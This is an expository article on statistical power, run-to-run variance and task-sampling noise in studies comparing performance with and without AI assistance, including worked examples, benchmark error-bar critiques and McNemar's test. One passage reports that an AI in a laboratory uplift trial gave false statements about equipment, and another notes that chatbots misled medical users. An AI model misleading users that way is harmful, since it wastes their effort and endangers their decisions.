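# Statistical power and run-to-run variance in studies that compare performance with and without AI assistance

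## What a with-and-without comparison measures

An uplift study measures how much an aid raises success at a kind of task. The aid may be an AI model, a software tool or a page of written instructions. Researchers test performance with and without the aid, using the same tasks or comparable groups of people, and subtract the unaided success rate from the aided one. Some studies concern productivity, such as whether a coding assistant speeds up programmers. Others concern danger, such as whether access to a model brings a novice closer to making a biological weapon or breaking into a network.

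Chance affects the results of any with-and-without comparison. An AI agent, which is a language model that works through a task in many steps using tools, can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. People differ in skill and have good and bad days. If a study has too few tasks, attempts or participants, these chance differences can look like uplift from AI assistance or hide real uplift.

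In a hypothetical study, an investigator gives an agent each of 100 tasks twice, once with a set of written instructions for that kind of work and once without. Each complete attempt from a fresh start is a run, and "with" and "without" are the two conditions. The agent passes 40 tasks without the instructions and 50 with them, so its success rate rises from 40% to 50%, or by 10 percentage points. It passes 30 tasks both times, fails 40 both times, passes 20 only with the instructions and passes 10 only without them.

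### Uplift on one task and on a hundred

A task's pass probability under each condition is the share of runs that would succeed if the agent repeated the task indefinitely. Uplift on a task is the pass probability with the aid minus the pass probability without it. If these are 50% and 30%, the uplift is 20 points, but no single pair of runs can show a 20-point difference. In half of all pairs, both runs have the same result. In 35%, the agent passes only with the aid, and in the remaining 15% it passes only without the aid, which makes a helpful aid look harmful.

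The uplift of the whole study is the average of these differences over the 100 tasks, and the observed 10 points is an estimate of it. The average can hide tasks on which the instructions hurt performance, and it can also be negative. Because "uplift" suggests improvement, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label and prefers "treatment effect". Some organizations use "uplift" only for help to people who mean harm, while others use it for any gain in human performance. In both cases, the underlying quantity is the change in success caused by having the aid.

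### Three questions for the same ten points

The standard error of an estimate is its typical distance, due to chance, from the true value. Calculating it requires specifying what would change if somebody repeated the study, which depends on what the 10 points are meant to show.

Suppose a firm runs these same 100 jobs every night and wants to know whether to keep the instructions. A repeat would use the same tasks, so only the luck of individual runs would differ. The standard error therefore depends on the run variance, which is the variance between repeated runs of the same task under the same condition, averaged over tasks. If the run variance is 0.12 in each condition, the standard error of the difference is √((0.12 + 0.12)/100) = 0.049, or 4.9 points. Differences in difficulty between tasks do not enter the calculation. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark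 binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, gives the limiting case. If a model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half, it scores 50% on every repeat, with no sampling noise. For 100 such problems, the textbook formula for a proportion, √(p(1−p)/n), would give a standard error of 5 points.

More often, the 100 tasks represent a larger class, such as bug reports in general. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random draw from an unseen population and aims to estimate the average over that population. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language summary of the same work, calls this population a "question universe". Under this view, a repeat of the study would use 100 new tasks. Because the instructions help more on some tasks than on others, drawing the tasks at random adds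 another term, the task-effect variance. If that is 0.05, the standard error becomes √((0.05 + 0.12 + 0.12)/100) = 0.054, or 5.4 points.

The extra term, which comes from the sampling of tasks, remains even when the agent is perfectly consistent. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions with no randomness, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Rerunning them on the same questions would always give the same gap, but another 100 questions could easily reverse it. In the earlier example, the standard errors with and without the extra term are close together when there is one run per task. With ten runs per task, they would be 2.7 points with the term and 1.5 without it, because extra runs reduce the variance between runs but not the variance from task sampling.

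Neither figure covers people using the agent, who bring their own prompts, misreadings and doubts. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 UK participants. Some worked with one of three chatbots from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using those models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. Users left out symptoms and passed over correct suggestions. Neither exam-style benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted these failures.

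Those models are old now, and the result does not carry over to every group of users. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial of 68 students, nearly all of whom had used language models before. Students with a model gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. Only a study with participants can show which of these patterns a given aid follows, and its standard error has to include the chance variation in who took part. With 100 participants, 50 in each group, and success rates of 40% and 50%, the standard error is √(0.24/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.099, or 9.9 points, which is nearly twice the figure for the agent.

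An analysis that doesn't separate performance on new problems from performance on the tested problems can produce an interval that is wrong for both. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems. Treating a model's 495 runs as 495 separate problems gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the 99 problems themselves. With intervals suited to new problems, 12 of the 15 neighboring pairs on the leaderboard were impossible to tell apart. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) similarly concludes that close ranks in public rankings of agents often support no winner once the ranking's target and uncertainty are explicit.

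Researchers disagree about which reading of a task set should be the default. Wang would confine the fixed-task reading to cases where the questions themselves matter, such as a published driving test or a famous open problem. Ye thinks it also suits the comparison of two models on one benchmark. The wider reading has a weakness too. Zhou and colleagues concede that they took the most recent problems available, so their data were not a random sample from a defined population. The wider reading still seems right for safety claims, because the concern there is not the 100 test tasks themselves. The fixed-task result is useful mainly for finding out whether the instructions had any effect, and it requires repeated runs of each task, because one run is not enough to estimate run variance. The 0.12 in the example would have to come from such repeated runs.

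### Significance, power and the factor 2.80

Even if the instructions had no effect, the two scores would rarely match exactly, so the investigator needs a rule for how large a difference counts as evidence. A false positive occurs when a study of a useless aid concludes, under this rule, that the aid has an effect. The significance level is the share of such studies that produce a false positive, and by convention it is set at 5%. Chance differences approximately follow a bell curve centered on zero, and 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.96 standard errors from its center, half on each side. Whether the observed difference of 10 points is significant depends on which tasks the conclusion covers. For tasks of this kind in general, the cutoff is 1.96 × 5.4 = 10.6 points, so the difference is not significant. For these exact tasks, the cutoff is 1.96 × 4.9 = 9.6 points, so it is.

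The opposite error is a false negative, in which the aid works but the study fails to show it. Power is the probability of avoiding that error when an effect of a stated size exists. J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a research center that runs randomized trials of anti-poverty programs, gives 80% as the typical target, so a study that meets it will still miss an effect of the planned size one time in five.

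The two conventions together fix the smallest effect worth hoping to find. Imagine that the true uplift equals the cutoff of 10.6 points. Estimates from repeated studies would scatter evenly around 10.6, half of them would fall below it, and power would be 50%. To reach 80%, the true uplift has to sit far enough above the cutoff that only 20% of the estimates fall short. On a bell curve, 20% of the area lies more than 0.84 standard errors below the center. The true uplift must therefore be 0.84 standard errors above a cutoff that is itself 1.96 standard errors above zero:

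minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.80 × standard error

For tasks of this kind, the minimum detectable effect is 15.1 points. Bloom (1995), in *Minimum Detectable Effects*, set out this reasoning for evaluations of job training and similar programs, and defined the term as the smallest effect that, if true, has a stated chance of producing a statistically significant estimate. The name is slightly misleading, because smaller effects can also be detected, though less often. An uplift of exactly 10 points would reach significance in about 46% of such studies.

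| What the 10 points are meant to show | What a repeat would change | Standard error | Cutoff at 5% | Minimum detectable effect | Power if true uplift is 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The aid helped on these exact tasks | Runs | 4.9 | 9.6 | 13.7 | 53% |
| The aid helps on tasks of this kind | Runs and tasks | 5.4 | 10.6 | 15.1 | 46% |
| The aid helps people (100 participants) | People | 9.9 | 19.4 | 27.7 | 17% |

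The figures in the middle three columns are percentage points. A study of 100 tasks has a roughly even chance of detecting a 10-point uplift, while a study of 100 people would miss it five times out of six.

Bloom preferred a smaller multiplier. If the only decision is whether a program achieved its intended effect, the investigator can use a one-sided test, which puts the whole 5% on one side of the curve. This lowers the cutoff to 1.65 standard errors, the multiplier to 2.49, and the minimum detectable effect for new tasks from 15.1 to 13.4 points. Miller and J-PAL both use the two-sided version, and the World Bank's *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs* assumes readers already know the 2.8 formula. A two-sided test is the safer choice for AI aids because they can do harm, which a test for improvement alone cannot detect. Instructions can lead an agent to a wrong approach, and a chatbot can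 mislead its user, as the medical trial showed.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a trial protocol that the researchers tried out on volunteers. They concluded that power and formal hypothesis testing do not suit uplift studies. They argue that regulators do not currently face a yes-or-no decision that depends on one number, and that close description is more informative. For example, their volunteers lost time to false statements by the AI about the laboratory equipment, which a success rate would not reveal. This is a good argument for watching people closely in early studies, but a weaker one against calculating power. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 practitioners and report that uplift results increasingly inform decisions on deployment and regulation. When someone quotes a difference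 in success rates in such a decision, the size of its standard error matters whether or not the researchers set out to test a hypothesis.

### Agents can start over and people cannot

An investigator can delete an agent's files, clear its memory, restore the original environment and run the same task again. Repeated runs make the pass probability measurable, so ten fresh runs with the instructions and ten without give a rough estimate of the uplift on a single task. Wang notes that people cannot be reset this way because they cannot completely forget what they have already thought. If someone works through a task without the aid and then repeats it with the aid, the second attempt measures the effects of memory and the aid together. Researchers therefore cannot observe the same person's first attempt at a task under both conditions. They have to compare groups, or give each person different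 tasks under the two conditions.

Cost limits the size of these studies. The 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. A study of that median size with two equal groups, a pass-or-fail outcome and success rates near 40% and 50% would have a minimum detectable effect of about 26 percentage points. Researchers also can't simply repeat a study when a new model comes out. One interviewee pointed out that they would have to recruit new participants, and another that people are more familiar with language models six months later, so even a faithful repeat would measure something slightly different.

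Even when an agent is reset between runs, the runs may not be independent. Zhou and colleagues warn that caching or drift on the provider's servers would break that assumption, and the practitioners described models that changed mid-study without notice. An investigator who finishes all the "without" runs in March and starts the "with" runs in April may mistake the effect of a model update for uplift. Running both conditions at the same time removes most of that risk.

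### What "without" stands for

Uplift is a difference, so its meaning depends on the baseline. Suppose people succeed at 50% of a set of tasks with a new model, 47% with last year's model, 40% with an ordinary search engine and 25% with no tool. The new model's uplift is then 3 points over last year's model, 10 points over the search engine and 25 points over unaided work. The 3-point figure is often the relevant one for a decision about release, because it measures what the new model adds when last year's model is already available. It is also the hardest to detect, since a study needs roughly eleven times as many participants to find a 3-point effect as to find a 10-point one.

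Paskov and colleagues found that some studies restricted the control group to internet search or non-AI tools, while others gave it access to human experts or alternative software. One interviewee observed that programmers already had autocomplete before the coding assistant Copilot, so studies of Copilot measure its advantage over autocomplete, not over no assistance. Two studies can report different uplift for the same model on the same tasks because their control groups had different tools.

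The control group may also use AI when the study intends it not to. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, safety researchers often allow the control group basic internet access, sometimes specified as "2023 level online resources" to exclude AI. But search engines now build AI into their results, and participants can open a commercial chatbot at home. Each lapse makes the control group more like the treated group and shrinks the measured difference. J-PAL corrects for this by dividing the minimum detectable effect by the difference between the shares of the two groups that actually received the treatment. If everyone in the treated group and a fifth of the control group use the model, that difference is 0.8, and the smallest effect the 100-person study can detect rises from 27.7 to 34.7 points.

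## Noise from the choice of tasks and noise from repeated runs

The standard errors for the 100-task study relied on an assumed run variance of 0.12 in each condition and an assumed task-effect variance of 0.05. The relative size of these variances determines how much a study can gain from extra runs.

### Splitting the variance

Suppose an agent attempts one task picked at random and scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The score varies both from task to task and from run to run. By the law of total variance, a standard result in probability, these contributions add up:

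total variance = variance of pass probabilities across tasks + average variance between runs of the same task

If pᵢ is the pass probability on task i and p̄ is the average over all tasks, this becomes

p̄(1 − p̄) = Var(pᵢ) + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The last term is the run variance, σ². For a single task, it peaks at 0.25 when the pass probability is 50%, and it is zero when the agent always passes or always fails. In Miller's example, pass probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so the variance across tasks is 1/12 and the run variance is 1/6, for a total of 1/4.

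An uplift study uses the paired difference, which is the score with the aid minus the score without it on the same task. The same law gives

variance of the paired difference = ω² + σ²(with) + σ²(without)

where ω² is the task-effect variance. Difficulty has dropped out, because a task that is equally hard under both conditions affects both scores equally. The two run variances add because good luck in one run has no bearing on the other. With N tasks, and K runs of each task under each condition,

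standard error = √((ω² + (σ²(with) + σ²(without))/K) / N)

Two small sets of tasks show why it matters to separate task noise from run-to-run noise. In the steady set, the instructions raise the agent's average score by 10 points on every task, but its score on the same task varies unpredictably from run to run.

| Steady set | Pass probability without | Pass probability with | Uplift (points) | Run variance without | Run variance with |
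|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 30% | 40% | +10 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Task 2 | 40% | 50% | +10 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Task 3 | 40% | 50% | +10 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Task 4 | 50% | 60% | +10 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Average | 40% | 50% | +10 | 0.235 | 0.245 |

In the uneven set, the agent's results vary less between runs, but the instructions greatly improve performance on one task, reduce it on another and make no difference to the rest.

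| Uneven set | Pass probability without | Pass probability with | Uplift (points) | Run variance without | Run variance with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Task 2 | 10% | 90% | +80 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Task 3 | 50% | 10% | −40 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Task 4 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 40% | 50% | +10 | 0.085 | 0.045 |

The average uplift is the same. For a study that draws 100 tasks from a large pool of either kind, the noise is not:

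| | ω² | Sum of run variances | Standard error, 1 run per task | Standard error, 10 runs per task | Standard error, unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady set | 0 | 0.48 | 6.9 points | 2.2 points | 0 |
| Uneven set | 0.19 | 0.13 | 5.7 points | 4.5 points | 4.4 points |

The uneven set gives the more precise estimate with one run per task, but the steady set is twice as precise with ten. More runs cannot reduce the uncertainty for the uneven set below 4.4 points, because another 100 tasks might include more or fewer of the kind on which the instructions greatly change performance.

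Pairing also helps more in the uneven set than in the steady set. With separate tasks for the two conditions, the variance would have been 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49 in either set. Pairing cuts it to 0.32 in the uneven set but barely reduces it in the steady set, where all the tasks are about equally hard. Miller's general formula subtracts twice the covariance between the two conditions' pass probabilities, so pairing helps most when the tasks that are easier in one condition are also easier in the other.

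Investigators have to estimate pass probabilities from a few runs, which makes the uplift look more uneven across tasks than it is. Even if the true uplift were 10 points on every task, the observed uplifts would vary. Wang therefore subtracts the variance expected from run noise, (σ²(with) + σ²(without))/K, to estimate ω². On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, estimates from five answers per problem had a typical error of about 70% without this correction.

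### How much identical runs differ

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured run noise in coding agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source software projects. Automated tests check whether the agent has resolved each issue. They used three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, a version of it with extra training for coding called DeepSWE-preview, and the larger Devstral-2. Each model worked in two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and feed the results back to it. The nano-agent scaffold was minimal, and R2E-Gym had more features. They tested each of the six combinations at its recommended settings and at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness. They ran every task ten times in each of these 12 configurations, for a total of 60,000 runs.

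Call one run of every task a round. Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten rounds differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation between rounds was 0.7 to 1.8 points. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym averaged 23.9%, for example, but its scores ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two rounds has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.5 = 2.1 points. A change to the agent that did nothing would therefore seem to raise or lower its score by at least 2 points about a third of the time. Published improvements are often that small. (Bjarnason and colleagues also calculate how many runs a comparison needs.)

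With 500 tasks, a standard deviation of 1.5 points corresponds to a run variance of 0.11, close to the 0.12 assumed for the 100-task study. Much of the variation in standard deviation among configurations, from 0.7 to 1.8 points, could be chance, because an estimate from ten scores is typically between 55% and 145% of the true value. Calculating the variance between runs separately for each task and then averaging over tasks gives a more precise estimate. In an example from Wang with 100 tasks and five runs, the variance of the estimate is about 500 times larger when it uses only the five overall scores.

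Most run noise comes from tasks that the agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym passed 34.4% of tasks on an average run. In five attempts at each task, it passed 52.9% of tasks at least once and 15.5% every time, so 37.4% gave mixed results. In *AgentLens* (2026), a mid-range model, GLM-5.1, worked through 32 test cases five times. It passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. The researchers chose that model because they expected it to be inconsistent.

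Averaging over tasks can hide much of the variation between runs. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of agents that speed up software, the same agent's reward on the same task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average, while whole-benchmark scores varied by only 0.6 to 3.9. Run noise can also be small on individual tasks. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer-use tasks five times each, and its scores were identical across runs on 48 of them. It averaged about 91%, which left few tasks where its success was uncertain. Run variance depends on both the agent and the difficulty of the tasks, so an investigator can't simply reuse a figure from another study.

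When a language model does the grading, it can add noise too. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) checked this in *MM-ToolSandBox* by having their model judge score the same recorded runs repeatedly. They also repeated the runs. The standard deviation was below 1.3 points in both cases.

### Why temperature 0 does not make runs identical

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the temperature setting controls how often it picks something other than the most probable one. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, so identical prompts should produce identical text.

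In practice, repeated runs at temperature 0 still differ. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points at temperature 0, no lower in any configuration than at the recommended temperature. Some were higher, such as 1.2 instead of 0.7 for Qwen3-32B in nano-agent, but with ten rounds each, that could be chance. Runs at temperature 0 diverged later, but still very early in a long run. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median first difference between two runs came at the 56th token, compared with the 5th at the recommended temperature.

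Each token depends on all the text before it, so a trivial difference can grow. In two temperature-0 runs on an issue in the web framework Django, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the model searched within a single file, inserted its code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify such differences, but did not test this.

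The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. The server splits its sums differently depending on the batch size, which is the number of requests it processes together, so a model's output depends on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the common explanation, that thousands of parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, is not the main reason. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gives exactly the same answer every time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the random seed does not remove this variation, because the seed controls only the sampling.

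Thinking Machines Lab asked one model for 1,000 answers to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten system was slower. In a separate test, its best version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

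Hardware can also change a model's score. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran small models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With the usual 16-bit numbers, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 points across the combinations. With more precise 32-bit numbers, its accuracy was the same on all 12. Rounding is most likely to change the output when the two most probable tokens are almost tied, which Yuan and colleagues found to be common in reasoning models.

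Chance would still affect the results of an uplift study even if the server always returned the same output for the same prompt. Adding instructions changes the prompt, which can change the agent's output from the first few tokens. With such a server, every rerun of a condition would repeat the same lucky or unlucky result, so the investigator could not measure how much of the difference between conditions came from chance.

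Lowering the temperature can also turn run noise into task noise, which repeated runs don't reduce. Miller imagines true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 100% at temperature 1. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every chance above 50% becomes 100% and every chance below 50% becomes 0. Run variance falls from 1/6 to zero, while the variance across tasks triples from 1/12 to 1/4. With one run per question, the total variance is 1/4 at both temperatures, but at temperature 0 extra runs no longer reduce any of it. Wang observed a similar shift in real comparisons on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Task noise dominated at temperature 0.2 and run noise at 0.8, with about the same total.

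Temperature can also change the score itself. DeepSWE-preview's score in nano-agent fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature 0, while Devstral-2's barely changed. Miller advises against lowering the temperature unless the study is about the model's behavior at the lower setting. For an uplift study, that means using the temperature at which people will run the agent.

### Which source is larger

Wang collected question-level results for many models on many tests and compared every model with every other, more than 100,000 pairs. For each pair, Wang calculated the variance of the paired difference. Where the models had answered each question several times, Wang also split this variance into run noise and task noise. This method shows whether a test has a typical noise level or whether the noise depends on the pair of models.

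Most tests turned out to have a typical level. For two models of similar accuracy p, each answering every question once,

variance of the paired difference ≈ p(1 − p)

This is also the variance of a single model's score, so the standard error of a difference is about the same as that of one score. Without pairing, the variance of the difference would be twice as large.

Wang's explanation is that, on most questions, models of a given strength either nearly always succeed or nearly always fail. The U-shaped Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution describes this pattern well. Under that distribution, half of a single score's variance comes from differences between tasks and half from differences between runs. If two models find the same questions hard, subtracting their scores cancels the variance from tasks and leaves the run variance of both models, which adds up to p(1 − p). For 100 tasks and scores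 of 40% to 50%, the rule gives a standard error of about 5 points, compared with 5.4 in the earlier example. The rule fails for the steady set, which has a variance of 0.48 instead of about 0.25, because all of its pass probabilities lie in the middle of the range.

Wang also found that run noise usually exceeds task noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, with about 1,000 answers per question, the standard error from the choice of tasks was typically less than half that from repeated runs. On SWE-Bench-Verified, it was about a sixth for two versions of a model that started training from the same point. Averaging repeated runs can therefore make a comparison much more precise. On HumanEval, a programming test with only 164 questions, a difference must reach 11 points to be significant for a model with 50% accuracy. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging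 over many answers lowers it to 2 to 4.

At low temperatures, however, task noise can be larger than the noise from repeated runs. On multiple-choice tests where models do little better than guessing, total noise is higher than the rule predicts. One coding system, SWE-Fixer, produced two outliers because it used a deterministic filter instead of drawing another answer from the model. Wang's data come only from tests that mark answers right or wrong.

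Extra runs can make an estimate of the difference between two conditions much more precise, but they add little precision to a single agent's score. Zhou and colleagues measured single scores on 99 programming problems, and about three-quarters of the variance came from differences between problems. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. The gain was small partly because single scores include all the differences in difficulty that pairing removes. They also used a fairly low temperature of 0.3, and on average each model gave the same result all five times on 80% of the problems.

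How far this applies to an aid is less certain, because Wang compared different models rather than one model with and without help. If a small change to a prompt affects all tasks slightly, task-effect variance should be low, as in the steady set. Instructions written for one kind of problem may have a large effect on those problems and none on others, as in the uneven set. Only repeated runs of the same tasks under both conditions can show which case applies.

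### Error bars that leave out the tasks

Many benchmarks run every task several times and use the spread between runs as the error bar. This is correct for a claim about those exact tasks, but a claim about tasks of that kind must also account for the noise from the choice of tasks. More runs shrink the error bar without reducing that noise, so the error bar understates the true error by a larger factor. With 100 tasks from the uneven set and 100 runs of each, the standard error calculated from the spread between runs would be 0.4 points, when the true figure is 4.4.

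Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, is the best-known example. Wang calls its confidence intervals incorrect because they leave out differences between tasks, and the practice has continued. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists the model Opus 5.5 at 64.8% ±3.1 on 66 tasks and describes the margin as reflecting run-to-run variance. If that is a 95% margin from five runs per task, the run-to-run variance is about 0.08. The total variance of a pass-or-fail score at 64.8% is 0.648 × 0.352 = 0.23, which leaves 0.15 for differences between tasks. Including those differences widens the margin to ±9.7 points, about three times the published one.

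A comparison of two agents is less noisy than this, because both attempt the same tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2% ±2.8, which is 6.6 points behind Opus 5.5. If we count only run noise, the margin on that difference is ±4.2 points, so Opus 5.5's lead appears significant. But if the task-effect variance is 0.05, as in the 100-task example, the margin grows to ±6.8 points and the lead is no longer significant.

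An independent reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0 found the same problem across the whole leaderboard. It used 52,104 public runs on 89 tasks and resampled whole tasks, so its intervals accounted for chance in which tasks were included. Of the 25 gaps between neighboring agents, 24 were within the noise. Only 23% of the gaps among all 325 pairs were, so the leaderboard could still separate most agents that were far apart. On the later version 2.1, Terminal-Bench listed the top two agents at 83.8% ±1.2 and 83.1% ±1.1. Each ± margin is about the size of one task, since one task out of 89 accounts for 1.1 points.

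The same error can affect with-and-without comparisons. *RecurSciBench* (2026) tests agents before and after they try to improve themselves, and calculates its standard errors from run variance alone. One agent scored 0.5053 ± 0.0058 before and 0.5090 ± 0.0035 after. That difference is within the noise even on the same tasks, and a standard error that also included variance from the choice of tasks would be at least as large. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) avoids confusion by stating that its interval of 0.305 to 0.326 holds the task set fixed.

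A single standard error can cover both sources of noise. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) ran each task three times per condition, averaged the three results, and subtracted one condition's average from the other's for each task. It then divided the standard deviation of these differences by the square root of the number of tasks. The differences vary both because the true effect varies between tasks and because averaging three runs leaves some run-to-run noise, so the standard error includes both sources without a separate estimate of each.

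### Differences that more runs cannot average out

Random noise is as likely to favor an aid as to count against it, but a systematic difference between the conditions biases the result in one direction, and adding tasks or runs won't reduce that bias. Differences in computing resources can cause it. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six settings for memory and processing limits. Under the strictest setting, the system shut down a task as soon as it exceeded its allowance. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest one, and chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time.

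Crashes explain only part of the gap. As the allowance rose to three times the benchmark's specification, the share of tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%. The success rate hardly changed, mostly because the agent would have failed those tasks anyway. Above three times the specification, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points, while success rose by almost 4 points. The extra resources made the test easier by letting the agent use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages or running heavy tests. SWE-bench tasks need less memory, and a fivefold increase raised scores by only 1.54 points.

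If an investigator ran the "without" condition under strict limits and the "with" condition under none, useless instructions would appear to add 6 points. In a study with a standard error of 5.4 points, that false uplift would usually not be statistically significant. In a larger study with a standard error of 1.5 points, it would be four standard errors from zero, so the extra data would make the wrong conclusion more convincing.

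Using the same limits for both conditions removes this bias, but the limits can still affect the uplift. Instructions that tell an agent to install a large package might help on a powerful machine and cause a crash on a small one. A study should therefore report its limits along with its result. It should also report the scaffold, because Devstral-2 scored 63.5% in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, a far larger gap than any run-to-run difference in that study. If an aid comes with a new scaffold, the comparison measures the combined effect of the two.

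Anthropic also noticed that success rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because servers respond more slowly when they are busy, but did not measure the effect. Randomizing the order of the runs is an easy safeguard. Both conditions then get a similar share of busy and quiet periods, so the time of day adds random noise, which the standard error can include, instead of bias.

Changes to the tasks can cause the same problem. Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 when it released version 2.1, and one agent's score rose by 12.1 points. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set resource limits that don't affect the scores, and gave every task eight hours, which leading models rarely exceed. An investigator who compared a "without" score from an old version with a "with" score measured on a new one would count the effect of these fixes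 as uplift.

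## Counting the tasks on which the two conditions disagree

When an agent attempts each task once under each condition, the whole result of a pass-or-fail study fits into four numbers. For the 100-task study they are:

| | Passed without | Failed without | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed with | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Failed with | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The 30 tasks with different results under the two conditions are discordant pairs, and the other 70 are concordant pairs. The 30 tasks that the agent passed both times count toward both scores, so they cancel when we subtract one score from the other. If the agent had instead passed 60 tasks both times and failed 10 both times, the scores would have been 80% and 70%, and the gain would still have been 10 points.

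Concordant pairs also give no evidence about the direction of an effect. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) derives this by assuming that the treatment does nothing, so each pair of results was equally likely to come out the other way round. Swapping two passes or two failures changes nothing, but swapping the results of a discordant pair reverses its direction. If the instructions are useless, each of the 30 discordant tasks is therefore a fair coin toss between "with" and "without".

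The concordant tasks still affect the size of the estimated effect. A 20–10 split among the discordant tasks is a gain of 10 percentage points if there are 100 tasks in total and 1 percentage point if there are 1,000, but the evidence that there is some effect is equally strong in both cases.

### McNemar's test by hand

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, compares the split with fair coin tosses. If b tasks pass only with the aid and c tasks pass only without it,

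z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

For the 100-task study, z = 10/√30 = 1.83, which is below the cutoff of 1.96. If the aid has no effect, the probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction (the p-value) is 0.068.

That calculation approximates the coin tosses with a bell curve, whereas the exact version counts the possible outcomes. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives an example in which doctors checked 21 children for oversensitive airways before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven children had the condition only afterward, one had it only beforehand, and 13 did not change. If each of the eight changes was equally likely to go either way, they are like eight coin tosses, which can fall in 2⁸ = 256 equally likely ways. One of these has no heads and eight have exactly one, so the chance of at most one head is 9/256. Doubling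 this to cover the opposite direction gives a p-value of 18/256 = 0.070. The bell-curve version gives z = 6/√8 = 2.12 and a p-value of 0.034, so only that version is significant at the 5% level.

The exact test is strict because the counts are whole numbers, so only certain p-values are possible. With eight discordant pairs, an 8–0 split has a p-value of 0.008 and a 7–1 split has 0.070. An aid with no effect would therefore produce a significant result only 0.8% of the time, rather than the intended 5%. The mid-p version is less strict because it counts only half the probability of the observed split. For the 7–1 split, it gives 2 × (1 + 8/2)/256 = 10/256 = 0.039.

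Fagerland and colleagues calculated how often each version gives a false positive in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. They also calculated the average number of pairs, over several settings, that each version needs for 80% power when the true difference is 25 points.

| Version | Average false positive rate | Highest false positive rate | Pairs needed for 80% power | p-value for a 20–10 split |
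|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 4.30% | 5.37% | 42 | 0.068 |
| Exact | 2.01% | 3.67% | 49 | 0.099 |
| Mid-p | 3.49% | 4.95% | 43 | 0.071 |

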